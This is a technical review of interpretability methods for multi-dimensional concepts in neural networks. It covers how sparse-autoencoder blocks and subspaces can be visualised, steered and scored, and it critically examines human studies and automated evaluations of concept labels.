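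To find out which method separates concepts correctly, we could run both on the same activations and look at the blocks that fall inside one MCD subspace. If those blocks vary independently, MCD has merged several concepts. If the position in one block helps predict the position in another, the BSF may have split a single concept.

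## How can a multi-dimensional concept be shown to a person?

Researchers usually explain a single direction by showing the inputs that lie furthest along it. This doesn't work for a subspace, because ranking inputs by the length of their activations ignores where those activations lie within the subspace. If the concept is days of the week, that position distinguishes Tuesday from Friday. Showing the top examples for each axis doesn't help much either, because the axes are arbitrary and rotating them would give different examples of the same concept.

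### The strongest examples can all look alike

Suppose a network has a two-dimensional concept for the paint on vehicles, with different colours in different parts of the plane.

| Picture | Position | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Red car | (6, 5) | 7.8 |
| Red van | (6, 4) | 7.2 |
| Red bus | (5, 5) | 7.1 |
| Blue car | (−4, 3) | 5.0 |
| White van | (−3, −4) | 5.0 |
| Green truck | (4, −3) | 5.0 |

The three longest activations all come from pictures of red vehicles, so a person who saw only those pictures would probably call the concept "red vehicles". MCD's prototypes can mislead people in this way because MCD ranks them by length.

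We can start with the picture that has the longest activation, then repeatedly add the one whose activation direction differs most from those already chosen. Here this picks the red car, the white van, the blue car and the green truck, wherever the axes point. In practice we would first remove very short activations, since noise can turn them in almost any direction. This method is better than showing the picture with the longest activation in each quadrant, which also gives one of each colour here but depends on where the axes point. If we turn the axes by 50 degrees, the green truck shares a quadrant with the red vehicles and drops out.

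No sampling method can cover a large subspace completely. If we split each axis into a positive and a negative half, a plane has four regions, but a 44-dimensional subspace has about 17.6 trillion. Real activations occupy only a few of those regions, so we could cluster the activations and show an example from each cluster, but the examples would depend on the clustering.

### What the displays show and hide

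| Display | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples with heatmaps | Where the concept is strong | Position inside the subspace |
| Outlined segments | Which object or part expresses the concept | Position, and patterns that cross an outline |
| Maps coloured by position | How position varies across a picture | All but three dimensions |
| PCA plots | How many examples are arranged | The remaining components, and whether the model uses the shape |
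| Tuning curves | Which values of a known variable activate an atom | Variables that nobody thought to vary |
| Sweeps | How the output changes as the position changes | Whether ordinary inputs reach the points in between |

Coloured maps are the most direct way to add position to a heatmap. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues apply PCA to all of a block's contributions to the reconstructions, then use the first three coordinates as the amounts of red, green and blue. In a picture of a rabbit, one SAE atom marks the ears and another marks the face, while the map for a single face block shows the nose and the eyes in different colours.

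The colours have no fixed meaning. PCA doesn't determine which end of an axis is positive, and swapping the ends changes the colours but not the concept. The same green can also mean unrelated things in two blocks. To help people interpret a position, Fel and colleagues adjust an image until its activation aligns with that point. Along a path through one block in DINOv3, the generated images change smoothly from leafy cabbage to cauliflower. Generated images can look unlike anything the model normally processes, so the researchers show real patches from the same regions beside them.

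### One curve instead of many curve detectors

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a well-known group of neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, so its tuning curve looks like a petal when drawn around a circle. SAE atoms fill most of the gaps between the petals but still divide the orientations among many atoms. Fel and colleagues found a single block that is active at every orientation, and the position of the activation within the block indicates which way the curve faces.

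The block had 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. To find out how it used them, the researchers fed the network synthetic curves at every angle θ and split the block's contribution into waves, or harmonics:

m(θ) = (a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ) + (a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ) + …

Each a and b is a fixed vector, and the formula omits a constant term. As the curve rotates through 360 degrees, the first harmonic goes round a loop once, the second twice and the third three times. Curves at 30 and 210 degrees therefore have the same position in the second harmonic but opposite positions in the first.

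Any response to an angle can be written as a sum of such waves, so finding some higher harmonics proves little. The researchers therefore kept only the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced the rest with equally strong noise, and repeated the analysis. The table shows each harmonic's percentage of the variance.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
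| Block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Noise clearly can't explain the second and third harmonics. But the block gives the first harmonic more weight than the network does, so a picture of the block makes the representation look more like a plain circle than it is. Higher harmonics arise whenever detectors respond to narrow ranges of angles, because building a narrow peak takes several waves. They may therefore reflect how narrow those ranges are, rather than separate variables that the network uses.

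Fel and colleagues conclude that some curve neurons read the second harmonic, because these neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. The symmetry is consistent with this conclusion, but a direct test would change only that harmonic and measure the neurons' response.

### Light and shadow in DINOv3

Nobody knows the correct positions for most concepts, but a computer can render a scene with exactly known lighting. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving the sun around and above them. They looked for blocks in DINOv3 whose contributions varied with the lighting across all twelve objects. Two blocks stood out. One varied with the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and the other with the amount of cast shadow.

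The length of the sunlight block's code followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. On the rendered pictures, the block's heatmap marks the lit regions, and its position orders them by how strongly they are lit. The block responds to every rendered object, which is good evidence that it represents lighting and not a particular object. But the researchers chose the block because it matched these same renders, so testing it on new objects would give stronger evidence.

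The match with brightness uses only the code's length, a single number, so it doesn't show that lighting needs several dimensions. It also complicates the usual reading of length as the presence of a concept, because a short code here may mean dim light rather than no lighting concept at all.

### Steering pictures in SDXL

SDXL generates pictures from text by removing noise in steps, so we can show a concept more actively by setting a block's position and looking at the resulting picture. Fel and colleagues prompted SDXL for a pretzel, held a 16-dimensional pretzel block at a chosen position for four steps, and compared the pictures from different positions. They chose positions that real activations had occupied, and the pretzels varied with the position.

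They also used a Kohonen map to make grids of pictures for a hat, a man and a cup of coffee. A Kohonen map lays a flexible grid over a cloud of points. It repeatedly takes a point from the cloud and pulls the nearest grid point and its neighbours towards it, until the grid follows the shape of the cloud. The researchers then generated one picture for each grid point.

Nearby pictures in these grids look similar, but the researchers say that the axes "aren't interpretable", so moving right doesn't, for example, make every hat wider. The grids give people an overview of a concept without suggesting that it has two nameable properties. Fel and colleagues argue that staying near real activations keeps the pictures natural. They support this with examples and their assumptions about geometry, but they didn't measure picture quality.

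### Colours, weekdays and ages in a language model

For text, researchers can vary one word in a sentence and plot the resulting activations. Bhalla and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and found that the activations for colours form a bowl-like surface, on which hue varies around the bowl and lightness varies along another dimension. The activations for ages and temperatures also form smooth shapes.

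Plotting a concept from an SAE changes the picture. Bhalla and colleagues took three atoms each for weekdays and colours and compared several plots with the original activations. Projecting the activations onto the space spanned by the atoms preserved the shape best. Using the strengths of the three atoms as coordinates worked less well.

They also coloured points around the weekday shape by the atom that responds most strongly there. Some SAEs divided the space into wedges and others used flat boundaries, depending on their design. A reader could easily mistake these boundaries for divisions in the language model.

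A tuning curve shows one atom's average activation for each value of an ordered variable. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) computes these curves and calls an atom selective if its peak is more than three times its mean. An atom that averages 7 on Tuesdays and 0 on the other six days has a mean of 1, so it qualifies. One that averages 2 on three neighbouring days and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.86, so it doesn't qualify, although it also responds on only some days.

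Sweeps show how the model behaves at each position. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested long sweeps on questions about ages, letters, weekdays and months, such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the layer 28 activations of Llama-3.1-8B across questions with the same correct answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the activation along it in 50 steps. They compared this with moving the activation in a straight line between the same endpoints.

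Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through neighbouring values in order, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any of those values. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a similar failure in a model that generates video of a car on a hill, where a straight path garbles the picture or makes the car jump to another place.

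The sweeps also show structure that a flat plot can hide. On a perfect circle, a straight line from Tuesday to Friday still passes the angles for Wednesday and Thursday in order, though its midpoint is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. If the model's answers depended only on the angle in that plane, they would not jump. The jumps suggest that the answers also depend on the distance from the centre, or that the curve bends through dimensions the plot leaves out.

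Straight-line distances in a plot can mislead for the same reason. When the concept was age, the distance between two points along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the distance between the model's output probabilities, measured along their own curve. The correlation was only 0.36 for the straight-line distance between the points.

Layer 28 is near the end of this 32-layer model, and each average is over activations with the same answer. The sweeps therefore show more about how the model turns an answer into words than about how it worked the answer out.

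### Describing a subspace in words

A subspace needs a description of the variable it represents and a description of the value at each position. Huang and Hahn (2025) offer a way to find both in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They rotate a language model's activation space and divide it into subspaces at right angles to each other, choosing the rotation that brings each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every subspace.

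This works because texts can share one property and differ in all others. Two texts about licences are close together in a subspace for topic even if their current words differ. In a subspace that mixes topic and current word, they would be close only if both matched. If the position in one subspace still gives too much information about the position in another, the method merges the two subspaces.

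To describe a position in a subspace, Huang and Hahn search about a million stored activations for those that point in nearly the same direction within that subspace, usually with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. They then look for what the matching texts have in common. For one occurrence of the word "a" in GPT-2 small, they found a different common feature in each of four subspaces: the current word is "a", the previous word is "under", the word is around position 118, and the topic is licences or permission. When they repeated the search for other words, each subspace kept its role, so "previous word" describes a whole subspace and "under" describes one position in it.

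The researchers also swapped subspaces between inputs and scored how concentrated the effects were, from 0 if they were spread evenly across the subspaces to nearly 1 if they came from a single one. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by grouping SAE atoms and 0.21 for a random rotation. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best settings, so 0.71 is probably somewhat too high.

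The descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of the matching texts. Half of the 4,000 texts in the search came from two narrow tasks, which limits what the matches could have in common. Some small subspaces had no clear meaning, and others changed meaning when a particular pattern appeared in the text. The search compares only directions, so it ignores any information in a vector's length.

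Other methods describe a single feature or activation in words, rather than a whole subspace. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inserts a single SAE feature into a language model's hidden state and has the model complete the phrase "The target concept is:". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines systems that describe a whole activation in English and then try to rebuild it from the description. We could apply either method to several positions in one subspace and compare the descriptions, but someone would still have to work out which variable connects them.

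### Interactive tools

Most interactive tools treat each SAE atom as a separate item. In *ConceptViz* (2025), a user types in a concept, finds atoms whose written explanations are similar to it, and tests them on new sentences. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) links related atoms in a graph for each layer. Concept Explorer, from *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, lets users zoom from broad groups of atoms to small neighbourhoods. If an SAE has one atom for each day of the week, these tools can help a user find all seven, but they aren't designed to show that the days form a circle.

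Huang and Hahn's web application comes closer, because it lets users browse the texts that match positions inside a subspace. *Neural Manifold Explorer* displays whole shapes in 3D, taken from a network trained to predict activity in the visual cortex of mice and from biological neurons. It is useful for comparing shapes, but users can't tell what concept a shape represents without labelled examples.

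### When a plot suggests structure that isn't there

PCA can make one smooth representation look like several different shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that when word representations consist of waves of increasing frequency, plotting the first two components gives a circle or an open loop, and a third component adds ripples. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss a related problem in neuroscience and warn that the most intuitive reading of a PCA plot can be wrong.

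Building a tuning curve from only a few waves can also give it misleading bumps. Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle and keeps only the first two harmonics. A January detector then responds with cos θ + cos 2θ, where θ is a month's angle from January. This gives 2 for January, −1 for April and 0 for July. The detector responds more to July than to April only because two waves can't form a clean peak. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found this kind of rebound in detectors for the number of characters in a line of text, and traced it to fitting a rippled curve into a few dimensions.

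Flat plots made with UMAP or the similar method t-SNE are riskier. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE can make data look more clustered than it is. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) recommends running such a method many times and showing how much the points move. This catches clusters that change between runs, but some plots of pure noise are also very stable, so it helps to run the method on shuffled data as well. Fel and colleagues used UMAP to display the pretzel block, so the generated pictures are better evidence than the shape of the plot.

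A ring can appear even when the plot doesn't use the atoms' directions. Peng and colleagues applied PCA to the strengths of selected SAE atoms, treating each atom as its own axis, and still found shapes like those in the original activations. These shapes came entirely from which atoms tend to be active together. Peng and colleagues say they chose the atoms and filtered the colours by exploring the data, so their plots show that such shapes can occur, but not how common they are. Any gallery of attractive blocks has the same limitation. A random sample, including the confusing blocks, would give readers a better idea of what a typical block looks like.

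Names for axes need similar care. Someone might call one axis of the cabbage pictures "leafiness", but PCA selected that axis for its variance, and the pictures along it may also differ in colour, texture and scale. A name is more convincing if researchers change only the named property and the position along the axis moves as expected. Fel and colleagues could do this with the sun in their rendered scenes.

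## What counts as understanding such a concept, and how can it be scored?

Understanding a concept can mean several abilities, and each needs its own test. For example, a person who labels a row of pictures "wheels" may still not know what else activates the concept or how it affects the model's output. The last column of the table gives invented results for a wheel concept in a classifier that recognises vans.

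| Criterion | Test | Wheel concept |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | People see four strong examples and one picture that doesn't activate the concept, and pick the odd one out | Pass: all four examples show wheels |
| Distinctness | People sort mixed examples of two concepts back into two groups | Fail: a second concept also shows wheels |
| Nameability | One person writes a label, and another uses it to predict which new pictures activate the concept | Fail: clocks and plates activate it too |
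| Agreement between people | Several people write labels independently | Pass: they all write "wheel" |
| Prediction of the model's behaviour | People predict how the "van" score changes when the wheels disappear | Fail: they expect a large drop, but the score hardly changes |
| Usefulness for a task | People look for a bias in the classifier, with and without seeing the concept | Fail: the classifier relies on street backgrounds, which the concept doesn't reveal |

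Here everyone agrees on a name that is too narrow, so agreement can't replace a test on new pictures.

In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a list of numbers. They scored each atom by how alike the places that activate it look and, separately, by how close together those places are. One atom was most active in the Middle East, but its strongest photographs included a wedding canopy and a dance scene, so it is coherent geographically but not visually. Some atoms with high visual scores responded to image artefacts around Greenland. Few people would call these artefacts a concept, but the atoms are useful for finding flaws in the training data.

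### What several dimensions add

To understand a multi-dimensional concept, a person has to know what the whole concept is about, what changes along it, and how its values relate to each other. For example, temperatures have an order, weekdays form a cycle, and vegetables are only more or less similar. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) explains that a model trained to recognise "contains vegetables" may separate onions from carrots within its representation of that concept, without labels for either. Someone who knows only the name "vegetables" would miss that distinction.

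The odd-one-out test covers the whole concept if the four matching examples come from different parts of the subspace. To test whether people understand what varies within the concept, we can take all five examples from it, with four from one position and one from another, such as four Tuesdays and a Friday.

Testing whether someone understands how a concept's values relate requires comparisons, such as whether Monday is closer to Sunday or to Wednesday. On the weekday circle, Sunday is 51 degrees from Monday and Wednesday is 103. Someone who imagines the week as a line from Monday to Sunday would wrongly choose Wednesday. Excluding ties, there are 84 such comparisons, and this person would get only 16 wrong. That score of 81% looks like good understanding, so the test should concentrate on questions where a line and a circle give different answers.

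People also already know the order of the days of the week, and could answer without learning anything about the model. A fair test therefore needs a control group that sees the concept's name but not the display.

### How automated scores work

Testing people is slow, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of atoms, so researchers usually let other models do the rating.

The most common method scores a label by how well a model can predict activations from it. A language model reads examples that strongly activate an atom and writes a label. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, reads only the label and some new text, and predicts how active the atom is on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In a version called detection, which takes less compute, the model only predicts whether the atom is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing,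 it judges whether the label fits marked tokens. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the benchmark SAEBench reports the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to pictures. They divided each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every cell. A language model read the captions and activations for five strongly activating pictures and wrote a label. It then used the captions of five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones to predict their activations. In one test the average correlation was 0.35, and it fell to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions.

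Intruder detection needs no label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) give a language model five short passages. Four activate the atom at about the same strength, and one doesn't activate it at all. The score is how often the model finds this intruder, and random guessing would score 20%.

We can also compare atoms with a bank of concepts that people have already labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, record which pictures activate each atom and which have an attribute such as a striped belly. They measure the match with

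F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of the atom's pictures that have the attribute, and R is the share of pictures with the attribute that activate the atom. A large dictionary contains some good matches by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE. They then change one attribute in a picture and check whether the matching atoms respond.

Monosemanticity scores measure coherence directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a separate vision network to measure how similar each pair of pictures is. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of the atom's activations on the two pictures. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, which would give an atom active on only 10 of 1,000 pictures a score below 0.0001. The reported scores reach 1.00, so the researchers presumably divided by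 the total weight instead.

All these methods score each concept separately, so they can't detect duplicates. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, used a language model to flag near-duplicates, such as "Fisheries" and "Fishing", in a list of concepts found in one text. Repeats made up 24% to 31% of the concepts from a language model trained to describe activations, compared with under about 10% for an SAE and for their own method.

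### How well do automated scores agree with people?

The table compares automated scores with human judgements. Two of the comparisons come from *C²R* (2026), which mainly proposes a method for training SAEs, and *From Input to Output* (2026), which mainly proposes an automated agent that interprets SAE features.

| Automated score | Human comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection (Paulo and Belrose) | Same task, 56 atoms | Rank correlation 0.85 |
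| Predicting activations from captions (Chiaburu and colleagues) | Similar task, 16 people, 14 pictures | Correlation 0.62 |
| Monosemanticity score | Which of two sets of pictures is more focused, 71 people, 1,000 questions | 79.0% |
| Predicting whether an atom is active (*C²R*) | Human judgements | 97.3% match, correlation 0.74 |
| Rating an explanation (*From Input to Output*) | Two people rating 40 features | Same pass decision on 38 and 37 features |

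Intruder detection has the most convincing result, because people and models did the same task and the model agreed with people almost as well as two people agreed with each other (0.87). But the human raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and the model's correlation with one of them was only 0.69. A version that takes less compute, using a small text-embedding model to compare the passages, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores.

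Chiaburu and colleagues' 0.62 is much less certain, because it comes from only two concepts, branches and water, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. For the monosemanticity score, agreement was 93.5% when the two sets' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but 55.7%, barely better than chance, when they differed by less than 0.1. The score can therefore separate very good atoms from very bad ones, but it can't reliably rank similar ones.

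A high match rate can also exaggerate agreement. Suppose two raters each answer "active" for 50 of 1,000 items and agree on 37 of those. They match on 97.4% of all items, but their correlation is only 0.73. Even if they never agreed on an active item, they would still match on 90%. A loose standard can also hide disagreement. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of 100 features mostly differed from human ratings by less than two points. Two points is a wide margin, since changing the sparsity of a standard SAE only moved the average from about 4.0 to 3.7.

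The automated scores don't agree well with each other either. Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs for 27 combinations of design, vision model and dataset, and found no clear correlation between the monosemanticity score and their label-based score.

A rater can sometimes score well without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results for 500 atoms of an SAE trained on GPT-2. The passages that activated an atom were usually cut so that the token with the strongest activation was in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and a different assumption about them lowers the 97.9% to 88.0%.

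This shows that the test has a shortcut, but it doesn't show that language models use it. In the few cases that could reveal whether they did, they rarely used it. When Chen cut passages at random points instead, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activations using the real labels and 0.01 using shuffled ones, so the labels do contain information. Reporting the score for shuffled labels alongside the real one would make it easy to check whether the score depends on the labels.

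### Why scoring single atoms can mislead

If an SAE covers the weekday circle with one atom per day, each atom's score depends on the label we test. Suppose the seven days are equally common and the label is "weekday". Tuesday's atom has P = 1 and R = 1/7, so its F₁ is only 0.25. If the label is "Tuesday", the same atom scores 1. Neither score shows that the seven atoms together represent a week.

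Klotz and colleagues allow several atoms to match one label, and count the label as present if any of them is active. This raises the score for "weekday" to 1. It works less well for their example of one atom that responds to stripes and another that responds to bellies. A bird with striped wings and a plain belly would activate both atoms without having a striped belly. The combined score records only whether the concept is present, not its position.

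Narrow atoms also get higher monosemanticity scores, for a similar reason. Suppose a concept has four equally common values, and two pictures have a similarity of 0.9 if they share a value and 0.3 if they don't. An atom for one value scores 0.9, while a block that covers all four scores about 0.45. A block for shadows could score even lower, because a teapot and a cow don't look alike even when both are in shadow.

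Labels based on when an atom is active can also hide that several atoms have similar effects on the model's output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found two such atoms in an SAE for the language model Pythia-160M. One was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", but their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to an activation changed the model's output in nearly the same way.

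A label can also be too broad for its atom. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how often a feature activates on new passages written to activate it. Eight features had label scores above 0.9 but were never active on the new passages, though the way the passages began may explain three of these cases. Similarly, if we label Tuesday's atom "weekday", it should stay inactive on most new sentences about weekdays.

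### What a score for a whole block would need

Fel and colleagues distinguish between which concepts are present and where the activation lies within each one. A score for a block needs to cover both. Existing methods can test presence if the examples come from across the whole block, not just from its strongest activations.

Position is harder to score because a block's axes are arbitrary. A test that correlates predictions with the first coordinate could give different results for the same concept, depending on which axes were chosen. We can avoid this by having a rater read a description of the block, look at a new input, and choose which of two reference examples it is closer to. Rotating the axes doesn't change the distances, and a rater who guesses will be right about 50% of the time.

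Yes-or-no questions can't replace this test. Zhang and Wang made incorrect descriptions of 80 artificial features by swapping medium and high activations, without changing when each feature was described as active. Yes-or-no scoring ranked the correct description higher for at most 22 of the features. When a model instead ranked three passages with low, medium and high activation, the correct description scored higher for all 80. For a block, we would need to sample different positions as well as different strengths.

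Paulo and Belrose have tried something similar for single atoms. In one version of their test, all five passages activate the atom, but one does so at a different strength. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The weak passages may have varied so much that one of them looked like the odd one out. A test of positions should therefore also be run in both directions.

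Researchers should then compare the score against baselines such as a shuffled description, a random group with as many atoms as the block, and a separate label for each atom in the block. If a rater predicts positions as well from seven labels for seven weekday atoms as from one description of the circle, the block hasn't helped the rater. A block also shouldn't score better just because it is larger.

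A block with a high score may still hold only part of a concept, because each part could have a sensible description. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's experiments, for example, some blocks split a shape between them. Distinctness tests on pairs of blocks would help find such cases. Finally, to test whether a person can predict the model's behaviour, we would move the activation within the block and ask them what the output will be.

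### Should a model's concepts match ours?

All these scores use human concepts as the standard, and some researchers question parts of that assumption. Paulo and Belrose argue that a person can understand an atom without being able to say what it means, as long as they can tell which examples activate it. A score based on labels would miss this kind of understanding.

A stronger objection is that a network may rely on patterns people can't recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that training an SAE doesn't guarantee that its concepts will match human perception. If a concept is faithful to the model but makes no sense to us, a low score correctly reflects our poor understanding of it. But, as in the dispute over image segments, the low score isn't a reason to discard the concept.

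This objection applies most to banks of labelled concepts, because an atom gets no credit for a concept that nobody listed. Chang and Krutsylo, who use objects to stand in for concepts, note that a model's concepts may also be properties shared by many kinds of object. Balasubramanian and Feizi partly avoid the problem by scoring concepts twice, once against a human-written list and once against the text, where the judge can accept concepts missing from the list.

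Automated raters don't settle the question, because language models learn from human writing and may miss the same things we do. Paulo and Belrose found that people usually did better than the language model at spotting intruders, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns too complicated for people to see. In Chiaburu and colleagues' study, the model predicted activations better than the average person, but the concepts were branches and water, which people can easily grasp, so the difference probably reflects how tedious the task is.

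People may score low because the concept is a jumble or because it follows a rule they don't see. To tell these apart, we could train a separate network to predict the concept's position from new inputs. If the network succeeds where people fail, the concept has a regular pattern that people haven't recognised. If it fails too, the concept may be a jumble, or the network may not have had enough data.

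## Do people understand the concepts these methods find?

Grobrügge and colleagues tested how well people understand the multi-dimensional concepts found by HU-MCD, the version of MCD that starts from image segments. People matched HU-MCD's concepts to pictures far more accurately than they matched MCD's or ACE's. The study is good evidence about the three methods as wholes, but they differ in so many ways that we can't tell from it whether subspaces are easier or harder to understand than single directions.

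### Matching a region to a concept

Each question showed a test picture with one region highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same class. The candidates came from the ten most influential concepts for that class, and each appeared as a set of its strongest examples. Participants had to say which concept the region belonged to, and could pick up to three candidates or none. They also marked the concepts they recognised and described each in one or two words.

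The 41 participants each saw five of the ten ImageNet classes and answered one question per method for each class. That makes 15 questions per person and 205 answers per method.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the other candidates | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
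| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The accuracies correspond to 144, 88 and 64 correct answers out of 205.

People recognised MCD's concepts about as often as ACE's but matched them less accurately. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class often look alike. A participant might recognise fur in three of the candidates but be unable to tell which one the highlighted fur belongs to. When the researchers counted only concepts that a participant had described differently from the other candidates, MCD lost almost a quarter of its recognisable concepts and HU-MCD lost about a tenth.

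To compare descriptions, the researchers used GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text. They measured the cosine similarity between these lists, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If people understand a concept, their descriptions of it should be similar to each other and different from their descriptions of other concepts. The average similarity was higher for descriptions of the same concept than for descriptions of different concepts by 0.21 for HU-MCD but only 0.03 for MCD, so two people describing the same MCD concept agreed hardly more than two people describing different ones. This difference is more informative than either average alone, because GloVe also gives high similarities to words that appear in similar contexts but mean different things, such as "black" and "white".

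Participants failed to recognise about a third of HU-MCD's concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues write that incoherent concepts are infrequent. That is hard to reconcile with this result unless many of the unrecognised concepts were coherent but unfamiliar.

### How much does the scoring matter?

The researchers treat 20% as the score for random guessing, which is correct if everyone picks one candidate out of five. But they don't explain how they scored an answer with several picks.

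If an answer is correct whenever the right concept is among the picks, guessing scores 20% with one pick, 40% with two and 60% with three. People who averaged 1.56 picks would score 31% by guessing, the same as the score for MCD. If the right concept must be the only pick, extra picks can only lower the score. The researchers probably didn't divide credit between picks, because all three accuracies correspond to whole numbers of answers.

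Neither rule is likely to explain the 39-point gap between HU-MCD and MCD. People probably pick more candidates when the concepts look alike, so the lenient rule would have helped MCD, while the strict rule would have hurt it and could have made the gap look larger than it is.

Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded participants who scored below 20%, or fewer than three correct answers out of 15. This rule has a 40% chance of excluding someone who guesses with one pick per question. Guessers who pass it average 27%, so the baseline for the remaining participants may be slightly above 20%, even under the simplest scoring rule. The rule applied to each person's total across all three methods, so it doesn't obviously favour any of them.

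The 615 answers are spread over 300 different questions, about two each. That is enough to compare methods on these ten classes, but not to tell which individual concepts people understood.

### Multi-dimensional concepts came first and last

HU-MCD had the highest accuracy and MCD the lowest, although both represent concepts as subspaces. ACE, which gives each concept a single direction, came between them, so the number of dimensions can't explain the ranking.

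HU-MCD also differs from MCD in how it segments images, how it masks them and how it displays concepts, showing people cleanly outlined objects instead of blocky regions. Any of these differences could have made its concepts easier to match.

The two methods also differ in their number of concepts. HU-MCD had at least 11 clusters per class, while Grobrügge and colleagues made MCD find at least five concepts so that there were enough candidates. MCD averaged only 4.8 concepts in Vielhaben and colleagues' experiments, so requiring at least five may have split some concepts into near-duplicates.

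The outlines are the greatest concern, because a person can match one neatly cut-out wheel to a row of others without learning anything about the classifier. To measure this effect, researchers could group the same SAM segments by colour and texture alone. If people matched those groups just as accurately, the high score would come from SAM rather than the classifier's subspaces. Researchers could also assign SAM's segments to MCD's subspaces to give both methods equally sharp outlines.

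### Why ACE scored 99% in one study and 43% in another

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on people in 2019 with much better results. They asked 30 people to find the one picture out of six that didn't belong with the others. People chose correctly 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled ones, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

In another test, 30 people chose between four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time, then described it in one word. On average, 56% of people used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions are reasonable, so different words don't always mean that people saw different things.

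These tests measure whether the examples of a concept belong together. Matching also requires people to tell the concept apart from others in its class. A method that found the same wheel concept five times could score perfectly on the 2019 tests but no better than chance on matching. The 99% and 43% results are therefore compatible, and the two studies also used different classifiers and classes. A test that people pass 97% to 99% of the time also leaves little room for a better method to show an advantage.

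Grobrügge and colleagues based their matching task on the one in the ICE study, in which Zhang and colleagues divided 157 people into nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three set-ups. Each person answered 15 test questions, each with five candidates. The table shows accuracy, with people's stated confidence in brackets.

| Classifier and pictures | NMF | K-means clustering | PCA |
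|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% (77.7%) | 66.3% (75.6%) | 37.8% (78.3%) |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% (69.3%) | 44.8% (75.1%) | 40.0% (76.0%) |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% (79.5%) | 78.6% (75.0%) | 57.0% (61.1%) |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three set-ups, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Clustering, which Zhang and colleagues used as a stand-in for ACE, scored anywhere from 45% to 79%. Much of a score therefore depends on the classifier and the pictures, and we can't compare NMF's 74.4% directly with HU-MCD's 70.24%. Even so, people did well with NMF's concepts, although it gives each one a single direction. The most serious gap in the HU-MCD study is therefore that it compared subspaces only with ACE and not with NMF.

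According to *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, the principal components of AlexNet, an older image classifier, are more interpretable than its individual neurons. So PCA's poor result also doesn't mean that its directions are the hardest to understand.

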